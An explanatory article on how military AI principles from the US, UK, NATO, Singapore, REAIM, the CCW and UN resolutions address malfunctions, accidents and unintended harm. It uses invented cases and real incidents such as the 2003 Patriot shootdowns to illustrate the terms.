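# Accidents and unintended harm from military AI in national and international principles

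## The principles and declarations, and what force they have

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supplies, recommend targets and steer drones, and some weapons can select and attack a target without a human operator. Any of these systems can malfunction, and some can work exactly as designed and still produce a result that nobody in charge wanted. Since 2019 governments, NATO and several international forums have published principles for responsible military AI, all of which touch on malfunctions, accidents or unintended consequences. The texts put the subject under different headings, such as reliability, governability or harm reduction. They also differ in which technology they cover and whom they commit.

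There is no treaty on military AI. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, the legal scholar Rain Liivoja (2025) argues that principles spread because states had no tailor-made legal framework and were unsure how to interpret the existing law, so they began to write guidance for themselves.

### From decision support to autonomous weapons

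Governments have no single definition of AI. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, acknowledges this and gives a working description. In that description, AI means that machines can do work for which people would need intelligence, for example spotting patterns, predicting events or recommending a decision. An AI application may guide a physical machine or operate entirely in software. The declaration treats autonomy separately, as a spectrum, and associates it with a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. By that description, a sea mine has some autonomy even without AI.

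The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has the widest list of uses. It is the text of the second REAIM summit on responsible AI in the military domain, a series that began in The Hague in 2023. In it, states mention intelligence and surveillance, command and control, training, information management and logistics. They call for particular policy attention to AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

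Militaries already use AI for target recognition and decision support. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. It also describes systems that recommend courses of action to combat commanders. In both cases a person can still decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening in those tasks.

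This difference determines which texts apply, because some cover all military AI and others only weapons. If a program wrongly labels a warehouse as a command post and an officer orders a strike on it, the principles written for autonomous weapons provide little guidance, even though the people inside suffer the same harm as they would from an autonomous drone.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies in either case. It requires commanders to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, to refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take constant care to spare civilians. States and people have these duties whatever tools they use. The UN General Assembly (2024), in *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, affirmed that international law, including IHL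 and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

### The texts

Liivoja dates the national and multinational texts and counts their supporters, and the UN publishes the votes in the General Assembly.

| Text | Date | Issued by | Scope | Supporting states | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven guiding principles under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 2019 | The convention's expert group (GGE); the member states endorsed them | Weapons only | Members of the convention, by consensus | Non-binding |
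| Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence (five) | February 2020 | US Department of Defense | All military AI | One | Internal policy |
| Preliminary AI guiding principles (four) | October 2021 | Singapore's Ministry of Defence | All military AI | One | National policy |
| Principles of Responsible Use (six) | October 2021; strategy revised 2024 | NATO | All military AI | The allies | Non-binding alliance policy |
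| Ethical Principles for AI in Defence (five) | June 2022 | UK Ministry of Defence | All military AI | One | National policy |
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | Summit in The Hague | All military AI | About 60 | Non-binding |
| Political Declaration (ten measures) | November 2023 | US and endorsing states | All military AI | Roughly 60 | Non-binding |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | Summit in Seoul | All military AI | About 60 | Non-binding |
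| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Military AI, chiefly outside autonomous weapons | 165 in committee (2 against, 6 abstaining) | Recommendation |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | December 2025 | UN General Assembly | All military AI | 167 (5 against, 5 abstaining) | Recommendation |
| Third resolution on military AI | October 2026 (committee stage) | First Committee of the General Assembly | All military AI | 171 in committee | Recommendation |

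The third REAIM summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The next is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

The principles differ more in their labels than in their contents. Some authors call their principles "ethical", others "guiding" or "responsible". Liivoja considers the choice inconsequential, finds no coherent ethical theory behind the word "ethical", and thinks some of the principles look more like prudence than ethics. The absence of the word "principle" does not mean much either. The states behind the Political Declaration speak of "measures", which sounds technical, but these overlap heavily with what other governments call principles, and the US State Department described the declaration as a "normative framework". The Blueprint's key propositions appear under the heading of implementation, where states "affirm",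 "stress" and "acknowledge" them.

The American, British and NATO lists are the easiest to compare because they have similar purposes and scope. Singapore's list shares much of their vocabulary but focuses more narrowly on managing risk. The CCW principles are the hardest to compare with the others. They refer variously to weapons, weapon systems, means or methods of warfare, and emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems, but not to AI as such. Liivoja still treats them as relevant to AI in weapons, since problems of machine learning, such as biased data and systems that go on changing after deployment, have come up persistently in the expert group's debates. That seems right, though the eleven principles do not extend to military AI in general.

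### Principle, binding rule and internal order

Binding rules of international law come from treaties or custom, and a state that breaks one is legally responsible to other states. International humanitarian law's rule against attacking civilians, for example, binds an army whether or not its government has endorsed a text on AI. A principle is a public statement of how a government intends to behave. Other governments can embarrass a state that ignores its own principles, but they have no legal claim against it for doing so.

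An internal military order, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the subordinates of whoever issued it, and an officer who disobeys can face discipline. But it gives foreign governments no rights, and the issuing department can rewrite it.

An internal order can turn a loose principle into a specific task. Under the first of Britain's five principles, human-centricity, officials should consider an AI system's effects on people over the system's whole life. In a later internal publication, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence told its staff to identify everyone a system might affect, including the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on them. Liivoja judges that the British principle goes well beyond what existing law requires of armed forces. By contrast, the states behind the Blueprint agreed that AI applications "should be ethical and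 human-centric" but did not explain the phrase. The Pentagon also followed up its principles. The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020, and the deputy secretary issued a memorandum on implementing them in May 2021.

The Political Declaration falls between a statement of intent and an undertaking. The endorsing states say that they "will" implement its ten measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. Each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration contains no reporting deadline, inspection or penalty. In the Blueprint, states commit to less, mainly further discussion, and they add that work on responsible AI should not hamper research, development and innovation.

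General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states. They are generally not legally binding, but they can help establish norms and provide a basis for negotiation, according to the Arab News article *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. They have practical effect inside the UN because the Assembly can assign work to UN staff. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the Assembly decided in resolution 80/58 to convene a three-day exchange among states in Geneva and had the office support it and write a factual summary.

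The principles do have a connection to law, though. All the multinational texts include a commitment to comply with applicable law, and Liivoja argues that the legal content doesn't end there. On this account, lawfulness is a necessary but insufficient condition of responsible use, and some of the other principles have substantial legal content of their own, so they may help governments interpret existing law or even develop it. The argument is stronger where a principle overlaps with an existing duty, such as the duty of constant care towards civilians, because the principle can give that duty more definite content for a new technology. It is weaker for an unexplained word like "human-centric", which gives a lawyer very little to work with.

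Principles can also become law more directly if states write them into a treaty. In May 2023 fourteen states, most of them Latin American, proposed a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, and the expert group has considered whether a future instrument should incorporate some existing principles by reference. This process is slow. On 21 November 2026 the convention's members extended their talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

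### The votes at the United Nations and the American position

The General Assembly took up military AI as a whole in 2024, on a proposal by South Korea and the Netherlands, the two governments that had hosted the first REAIM summits. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends drafts to the full Assembly, approved the text by 165 votes to 2. Only North Korea and Russia voted against, and six states abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States was not among those abstaining. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a specific focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, which the CCW group was already discussing.

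A year later, almost as many states voted in favour, but the opposition had changed. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (United Nations, 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, links the change in American voting that autumn to the re-election of the president.

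Such large majorities are easier to assemble for a text that requires little of states. Resolution 80/58 committed states to an exchange of views. At the same meeting, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. A vote for resolution 80/58 is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept a specific limit on its own forces.

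The Geneva exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary steps such as exchanging information. Participants reached no consensus beyond broad agreement that more consultations would be useful, and the Russian representative firmly opposed any binding measure. On 30 October the First Committee nonetheless approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). Its sponsors added a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, a more organised form of the June meeting.

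American diplomats argued in the committee's 2026 debates that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reports. The Trump administration officially calls all AI "superintelligence", so the objection covers military AI in general. The United States also voted against the majority on autonomous weapons, which the Assembly treats in a separate resolution. It proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding mechanism, according to Thanh Niên's *LHQ tranh luận về 'rô bốt sát thủ'*.

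The American votes at the UN are poor evidence of the country's policy on its own texts. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are internal documents, which the Pentagon's leaders can keep, rewrite or neglect under their 2026 AI strategy regardless of those votes. The Political Declaration contains no procedure for withdrawal, and the count of roughly 60 endorsers dates from 27 November 2024, two months before the administration that launched it left office. American officials have since expressed a preference for voluntary commitments outside the UN. All three texts fit that preference, so the government could keep them without contradicting itself. It could just as easily let them lapse, because no other state has a legal right to insist on them.

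## What counts as an accident

Most of the published principles refer to failures, unintended behaviour or unintended consequences without defining these terms. Under the American principle of governability, for example, the Department of Defense undertakes to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keep the ability to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. The department reprinted the principle in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but the directive's glossary has no entry for either phrase. The omission matters in practice because an officer who has to switch off any system that shows unintended behaviour needs to know whether that includes a weapon that causes a disaster while following its programming.

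### The terms and the Pentagon's two definitions

A malfunction, or failure, happens when a system does not do what its designers built it to do, such as when a radar stops turning or a program crashes. Unintended behaviour is broader and covers anything a system does that its designers or users did not mean it to do, even when every part works. One old story, possibly apocryphal, concerns a program that had no fault to repair. It seemed to have learned to recognise tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story appears in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

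An unintended consequence is an effect that nobody meant, whatever caused it. Suppose a guided bomb destroys an electrical substation that supplies an enemy headquarters, but the substation turns out to power a hospital too, and patients die. An off-switch would not have saved them, because the bomb hit its intended target without malfunctioning.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Incidental harm is the civilian harm that a commander expects when deciding to attack a lawful target, so it is not an accident.

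An accident is a harmful or dangerous event that nobody in charge of the system intended, whether or not anything in the system broke. UNIDIR uses the term a little more narrowly, counting only failures that harm people, including harm at a time or place that nobody intended. Under that definition, the mistaken destruction of an empty vehicle would be a failure but not an accident. *Unintentional risks* (Borrie 2016), a presentation for UNIDIR, treats risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences, and "unintentional risks" as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended.

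The Pentagon's definition of failure is much wider than the ordinary one. It covers an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", as well as any actual or perceived loss of function. The causes it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. UNIDIR adopted the definition from the directive's 2012 edition. Because the definition is so broad, a contractor cannot escape scrutiny by showing that the equipment worked, but the word "failure" gives an investigator almost no indication of what to fix.

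For the Pentagon, an engagement is unintended if someone uses force against people or things that the commanders or operators had not meant to target. The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, required that the force result in damage. The 2023 wording dropped this requirement, so a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft now counts.

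These definitions serve a policy of reducing failures. The Pentagon says it aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and that this does not mean taking the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for ensuring that minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set.

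The definitions apply only to weapons. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems other than weapons, and it probably excludes programs that only recommend targets to a headquarters. The wording may change. In the summer of 2026, the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

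### Six test cases

The invented cases below show which words fit which kind of event. Case D is a contrast, since it involves no accident.

| Case | What happens | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A. Faulty sensor | A sensor fault makes an armed drone miss an enemy vehicle and hit a house | Malfunction, unintended behaviour, unintended consequence, unintended engagement, accident |
| B. Untested conditions | A drone that works to specification, and passed its trials in a desert, attacks a bus in a snow-covered town | Unintended behaviour, unintended consequence, unintended engagement, accident |
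| C. Wrong recommendation | A program labels a civilian warehouse as a command post, and a hurried officer accepts the label and orders a strike | Unintended consequence, accident; possibly unintended engagement |
| D. Foreseen deaths | A commander strikes an ammunition depot, correctly expecting two civilian deaths and lawfully judging that they are not excessive | Incidental harm |
| E. Deception | Enemy troops send false signals, and a drone takes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher and destroys it | Unintended consequence, unintended engagement, accident |
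| F. Two systems | The automated defences of two states react to each other's movements and exchange fire before anybody can step in | Unintended consequence, accident |

Case A is the easiest to classify, because an investigator can point to the broken part. Even here, the vocabulary covers only harm that comes from firing. If the fault instead kept an air-defence battery from firing at a missile, and the missile hit a barracks, that would be a malfunction and an accident. However, there is no counterpart to "unintended engagement" for a failure to fire.

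In case B, the answer depends on whether one compares the drone with its specification or its purpose. The drone meets its specification, so in the narrow sense it has not malfunctioned, but it does something that no one wanted. The Pentagon's phrase "as intended or designed" allows both comparisons, and its list of causes includes unanticipated situations, so the department would call this a failure. AI researchers call the underlying problem distributional shift, which means that the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. UNIDIR asks how designers could ensure that a weapon detects such a change, for instance when it moves from a place where it may fire on any unidentified moving vehicle to one where an ambulance or a bus full of civilians is present. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumes that a weapon can complete lawful engagements under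 most operating conditions and concentrates on its safety, though he admits that this assumption is contestable.

The Pentagon's definitions are hardest to apply to case C. The officer meant to hit that building and did, so on a literal reading the warehouse was the intended target. A more sensible reading takes account of what the officer believed was inside, which makes the engagement unintended. The published wording does not settle which reading applies. It is also unclear whether the program malfunctioned, because a classifier built to be right in 95 cases out of 100 performs as designed even when it gets the other five wrong. The officer's part in the error may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

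Case D involves no accident only if the commander's estimate is correct. If twelve people die because a family was sheltering unseen in the next cellar, the ten extra deaths are an unintended consequence. The Pentagon would go further and class collateral damage above the lawful or authorised level as an unintended engagement, even though the bomb struck the right target. The term therefore covers both hitting the wrong target and doing too much harm around the right one. A targeting system could also increase civilian deaths without any mistake, and so without any recorded accident, by making more lawful strikes like the one in Case D possible.

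Case E counts as an accident even though the enemy planned it, because the definition depends on the intentions of the people in charge of the system, and none of them wanted to destroy a civilian lorry. An accident doesn't require a malfunction either, and the sensor may have picked up the false signals accurately. The Pentagon's directive treats spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, as it does coding errors, and requires testing to give confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. That makes sense for a buyer of weapons, who has to expect an enemy, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to divide the blame between the enemy and the people it deceived.

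In case F, each defence may do what its designers and commanders want, including returning fire, and the harm comes from the combination. UNIDIR compares the problem to "flash crashes" in financial markets, in which trading algorithms interact in unplanned ways and their speed makes matters worse. It lists such inadvertent interactions, which it labels "flash war", among the potential causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Neither side can properly test for the interaction in advance, because neither has the other's software. Each is also likely to see the other's shots as an attack, at least at first.

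### Accidents with automated weapons

The closest real counterpart to case A happened at Lohatla, South Africa, on 12 October 2007, when an anti-aircraft gun with automated controls fired uncontrollably during an exercise, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer error, but the military's inquiry reportedly traced the accident to a mechanical fault. Either cause would make the event a malfunction, though the two would need different fixes.

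The shootings of friendly aircraft by American Patriot batteries in 2003 are much better documented, and they fit no single case. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

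Late on 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight profile met the criteria that a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

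The official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight groups of contributory factors. The Army had programmed the computer with broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when it could have used the known threat from Iraq. It had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. The investigators described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it lacked its normal links to headquarters.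 They thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

Only the Tornado's IFF equipment malfunctioned in the narrow sense. Patriot's software correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that those criteria should never have covered, as in case B, and the crew accepted the result, as in case C.

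In the second shooting, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how a safety measure contributed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the laboratory's study of the shootings. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby. Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and found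 the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircrew mistook for an enemy one. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat and that about 60 Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could produce a shooting. Over the same period, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, eight with confirmed success and one with probable success.

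Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. Two wrong shootings in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. Those two were also 18 per cent of the 11 times Patriot engaged anything, a figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory described as unacceptable. The rate per sortie would matter to a pilot planning a flight, and the rate per engagement to an officer wondering whether to believe the screen.

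The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control.

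Similar mistakes still happen. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The Houthis had been attacking the carrier's group with missiles and drones. Both aviators survived. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy's investigators attributed the misidentification, and a near miss of a second jet, partly to a lack of joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The published summary of their findings mentions no technical fault.

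### Whether organisations can prevent accidents

Hawley calls the Patriot shootings "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts depend on each other in so many ways that a fault in one place may show up somewhere else, and operators cannot tell what has gone wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. A tightly coupled system has "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so one event leads straight to the next and nobody has time to step in.

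High-reliability theory is the more hopeful view. Its proponents point to organisations that handle dangerous technology with fewer accidents than expected, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They attribute this to good management, which puts safety first, adds backups, trains people constantly, lets those on the spot respond to surprises, and keeps looking for small errors before they grow.

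UNIDIR reproduces the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the two theories, in which the two sides disagree on nearly every point. For example, high-reliability theorists hold that backups make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Perrow's side replies that every backup adds complexity, can hide faults from the operators and encourages them to take risks.

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists disagree more fundamentally over who should make decisions. Perrow argues that complexity requires people on the spot to decide, while tight coupling requires central control, so no organisation can meet both demands at once in a system that has both properties. High-reliability theorists reply that a shared culture lets people act separately and still respond in the same way. Perrow's side objects that such a culture needs military discipline and isolation, which are incompatible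 with democratic values.

High-reliability theorists think organisations can learn from trial and error and rehearse the remaining dangers in simulations. Their critics answer that organisations deny responsibility, report badly and cannot train for events they have not imagined. The Patriot case gives the critics some support. According to a December 2004 *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

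The F/A-18 shooting is also good evidence for Perrow's argument about backups. Commanders added a precaution after the first accident, it interacted with the automatic mode in a way the officer in charge did not foresee or did not remember, and a pilot died. But much of what went wrong was ordinary neglect. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army nonetheless cut the training and experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to have done well. Hawley judges that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 or in 2017. If so, their accidents do not refute the theory that such organisations can prevent accidents.

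The *Gettysburg* shooting is more awkward for high-reliability theory, since aircraft carrier operations are among its standard examples. However, the theory's evidence comes from the flight deck, and the mistake occurred on an escort ship whose crew had trained too little with the carrier group. These cases suggest that better organisation would probably have prevented each shooting but would not have eliminated the risk. The two theories are compatible to that extent. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable does not specify how often they happen, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to field a weapon.

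UNIDIR doubts that the methods of high-reliability organisations carry over to autonomous weapons. Those methods depend on alert people, and autonomous weapons are meant to operate without them for much of the time. Machine learning adds to the problem, because even the operators may not understand what a trained system has learned, and observing it in tests does not prove how it will behave. An enemy will also try to make it fail. Safety also conflicts with other aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and may not want it to be too predictable, because the enemy could then counter it more easily.

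UNIDIR considers keeping a person in charge an insufficient remedy on its own. Automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, and often leaves them watching a machine without being able to see why it acts as it does. Hawley reaches the same conclusion from experience with Patriot, writing that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated. After 2003, the Army added checks on decisions to fire, and it now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that operational tests still produced similar incidents, especially when events did not follow the script.

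Hawley does not conclude that armies should avoid automation, because people cannot keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles and a crew that interferes too much could lose the battle. Requiring permission to fire is also risky, since there is often too little time to ask for it when a ballistic missile is on its way. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission, and they launched nothing more in that campaign. Hawley attributes the absence of further attacks to luck.

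UNIDIR set out three options for governments. They could prohibit autonomous weapons or suspend their introduction until standards for preventing accidents were agreed, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to introduce them. They could agree on technical standards for testing, risk assessment and training. Or they could at least bring accidents into the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, which had focused on responsibility for unlawful attacks. UNIDIR thought a prohibition unlikely and suspected that reliable fail-safes might prove a "pipe dream". In 2016 it wrote that few, if any, generally autonomous weapons were in service. By February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was using the V2U, an armed drone that Just Security describes as reportedly able to find, select and attack a target without an operator.

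## Accidents as a failure of reliability

Several governments have based their principles for military AI partly on reliability, which engineers define as the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated time. These governments treat an accident as the result of a system that was not reliable enough. Their remedy is to define the system's task, test it thoroughly and keep checking it in service.

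If a drone's equipment breaks down at a steady average rate of once in 1,000 flying hours, its chance of completing a ten-hour flight without a breakdown is e^(−10/1,000), or about 99 per cent. For single-use equipment, such as missiles, engineers count failures per use. Both kinds of failure rate apply only under the stated conditions, and the same drone may break down much more often in freezing rain.

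### How the texts use the word

Singapore draws the most detailed distinctions between these risks. *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2021) set out four "preliminary" principles, and Singapore matched each to a risk in a 2025 submission to the United Nations. "Responsible" covers emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when a system runs. Systems must have well-defined intended uses, and developers and users are both responsible for the outcomes. "Reliable" covers errors and inaccuracies in a system's output. Developers should test a system to a level that suits its intended use, minimise unintended bias and make the output consistent. "Robust" covers attacks that exploit the AI, and "safe" covers failures where safety is critical.

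Singapore therefore treats reliability quite narrowly, as the quality of a system's output. A program can be consistent and still produce bad output, for example by mistaking every bus for a troop carrier. The safety principle is broader, but it does not mention civilians. It covers platforms and the "surrounding assets and personnel", which most naturally means Singapore's own forces.

Paragraph 9(d) of REAIM's Blueprint for Action treats reliability much more broadly. In it, states agree that AI applications need safeguards against "malfunctions or unintended consequences", including those from biased data or algorithms, to ensure "reliability and trustworthiness". A system that works perfectly can still have unintended consequences, as when a bomb works as intended but cuts off a hospital's electricity. The states either stretched "reliability" to cover such cases or meant "trustworthiness"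 to cover them, and they defined neither term. Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, endorsed the Blueprint as aligned with Singapore's own approach, so the difference in classification does not seem to have troubled his government.

The American and NATO reliability clauses describe a procedure. In *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Defense promises "explicit, well-defined uses" for its AI, with testing and assurance of its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. NATO adopted nearly the same sentence in 2021 but replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness" and added certification by NATO or national authorities. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* does not contain the word "reliability", but its measures H and I address the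 same subject, and measure I also deals with systems that keep learning. All three texts put unintended consequences in a separate provision on governability, which is measure J in the declaration. Britain has a reliability principle but deals with unintended harm elsewhere, and the CCW's expert group discusses reliability together with predictability.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the text of the A Coruña summit in February 2026, drops the Blueprint's sentence that made accident prevention part of reliability, and it mentions neither malfunctions nor unintended consequences. States recognise "challenges related to reliability", among other things, and propose to meet them by advancing the field of AI assurance, but they warn that AI may advance faster than assurance methods. The text now mentions unanticipated and emergent behaviour under risk assessment, and it adds a recommendation to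 set up incident reporting. An officer who has to prevent accidents would probably find it more useful than the Blueprint, because it contains more specific tasks.

The change does not repudiate the Blueprint, since the states also commit to making industry more aware of it. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including Singapore and Britain but not the United States, whereas about 60 supported the Blueprint.

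| Text | What its reliability wording covers | Where accidents come in |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Defined uses, lifelong testing and assurance | Governability |
| Singapore, 2021 | Errors, bias, inconsistent output | All four principles |
| NATO, 2021 | Defined uses, lifelong testing, certification | Governability |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Defined uses, lifelong testing, monitoring of learning systems | Preamble and measure J |
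| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Safeguards against malfunctions, unintended consequences and bias | Reliability itself |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | A challenge for the field of assurance | Risk assessment, incident reporting |

International humanitarian law does not expressly require weapons to be reliable. Liivoja argues that it requires this indirectly, because an operator who cannot anticipate what an unreliable system will do can hardly take the precautions that the law demands. Human rights law also protects the operators, and courts have indicated that a state may breach its soldiers' right to life if inadequate equipment contributes to their deaths.

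### From a defined use to monitoring in service

Under Measure H of the Political Declaration, states should give each AI capability an explicit use and engineer it for that use. This measure comes first in practice, because nobody can measure a system's failure rate without knowing what the system is for. The drone in case B passed its trials in a desert, so its use might properly be defined as finding and attacking tracked armoured vehicles in open desert, by day, in an area that civilians have left. A loose definition can lead to accidents, as in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that fit its broad criteria.

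In the 2026 REAIM text, states recommend linking each system to the uses for which testers have validated it. If armed forces kept a list of these uses, a commander could check whether a planned mission was on it. The recommendation suits a missile seeker better than a general-purpose language model, which a staff officer might use both to summarise reports and to suggest targets. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from newer models that can do many complex ones, and it keeps its 2021 principles for both. Its reliability principle would require a definition and a set of tests for each of the officer's uses, and probably some way to stop the officer from using the model for anything else.

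Testing includes verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. The desert drone would pass verification even if its specification omitted snow. Only validation under realistic conditions could catch the omission, and only if someone thought to test the drone in a snowy town. NATO says that allied test centres should be able to try AI under a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions. In 2024 it also conceded that it needed to know more about which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies were available. Singapore and the REAIM states scale the amount of testing to the intended use or the risk. None of these texts specifies a number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

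Assurance is the wider work of collecting evidence that a system is fit for its use, and it continues after delivery. NATO commits itself to risk assessments before deployment. The REAIM states recommend keeping audit trails and updating the assessments as the system, its surroundings and the threat change. Their recommendation on incident reporting matters most for reliability, because reports from the field are the only direct evidence of how a system behaves in war. Certification may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer few standards or measures specific to AI.

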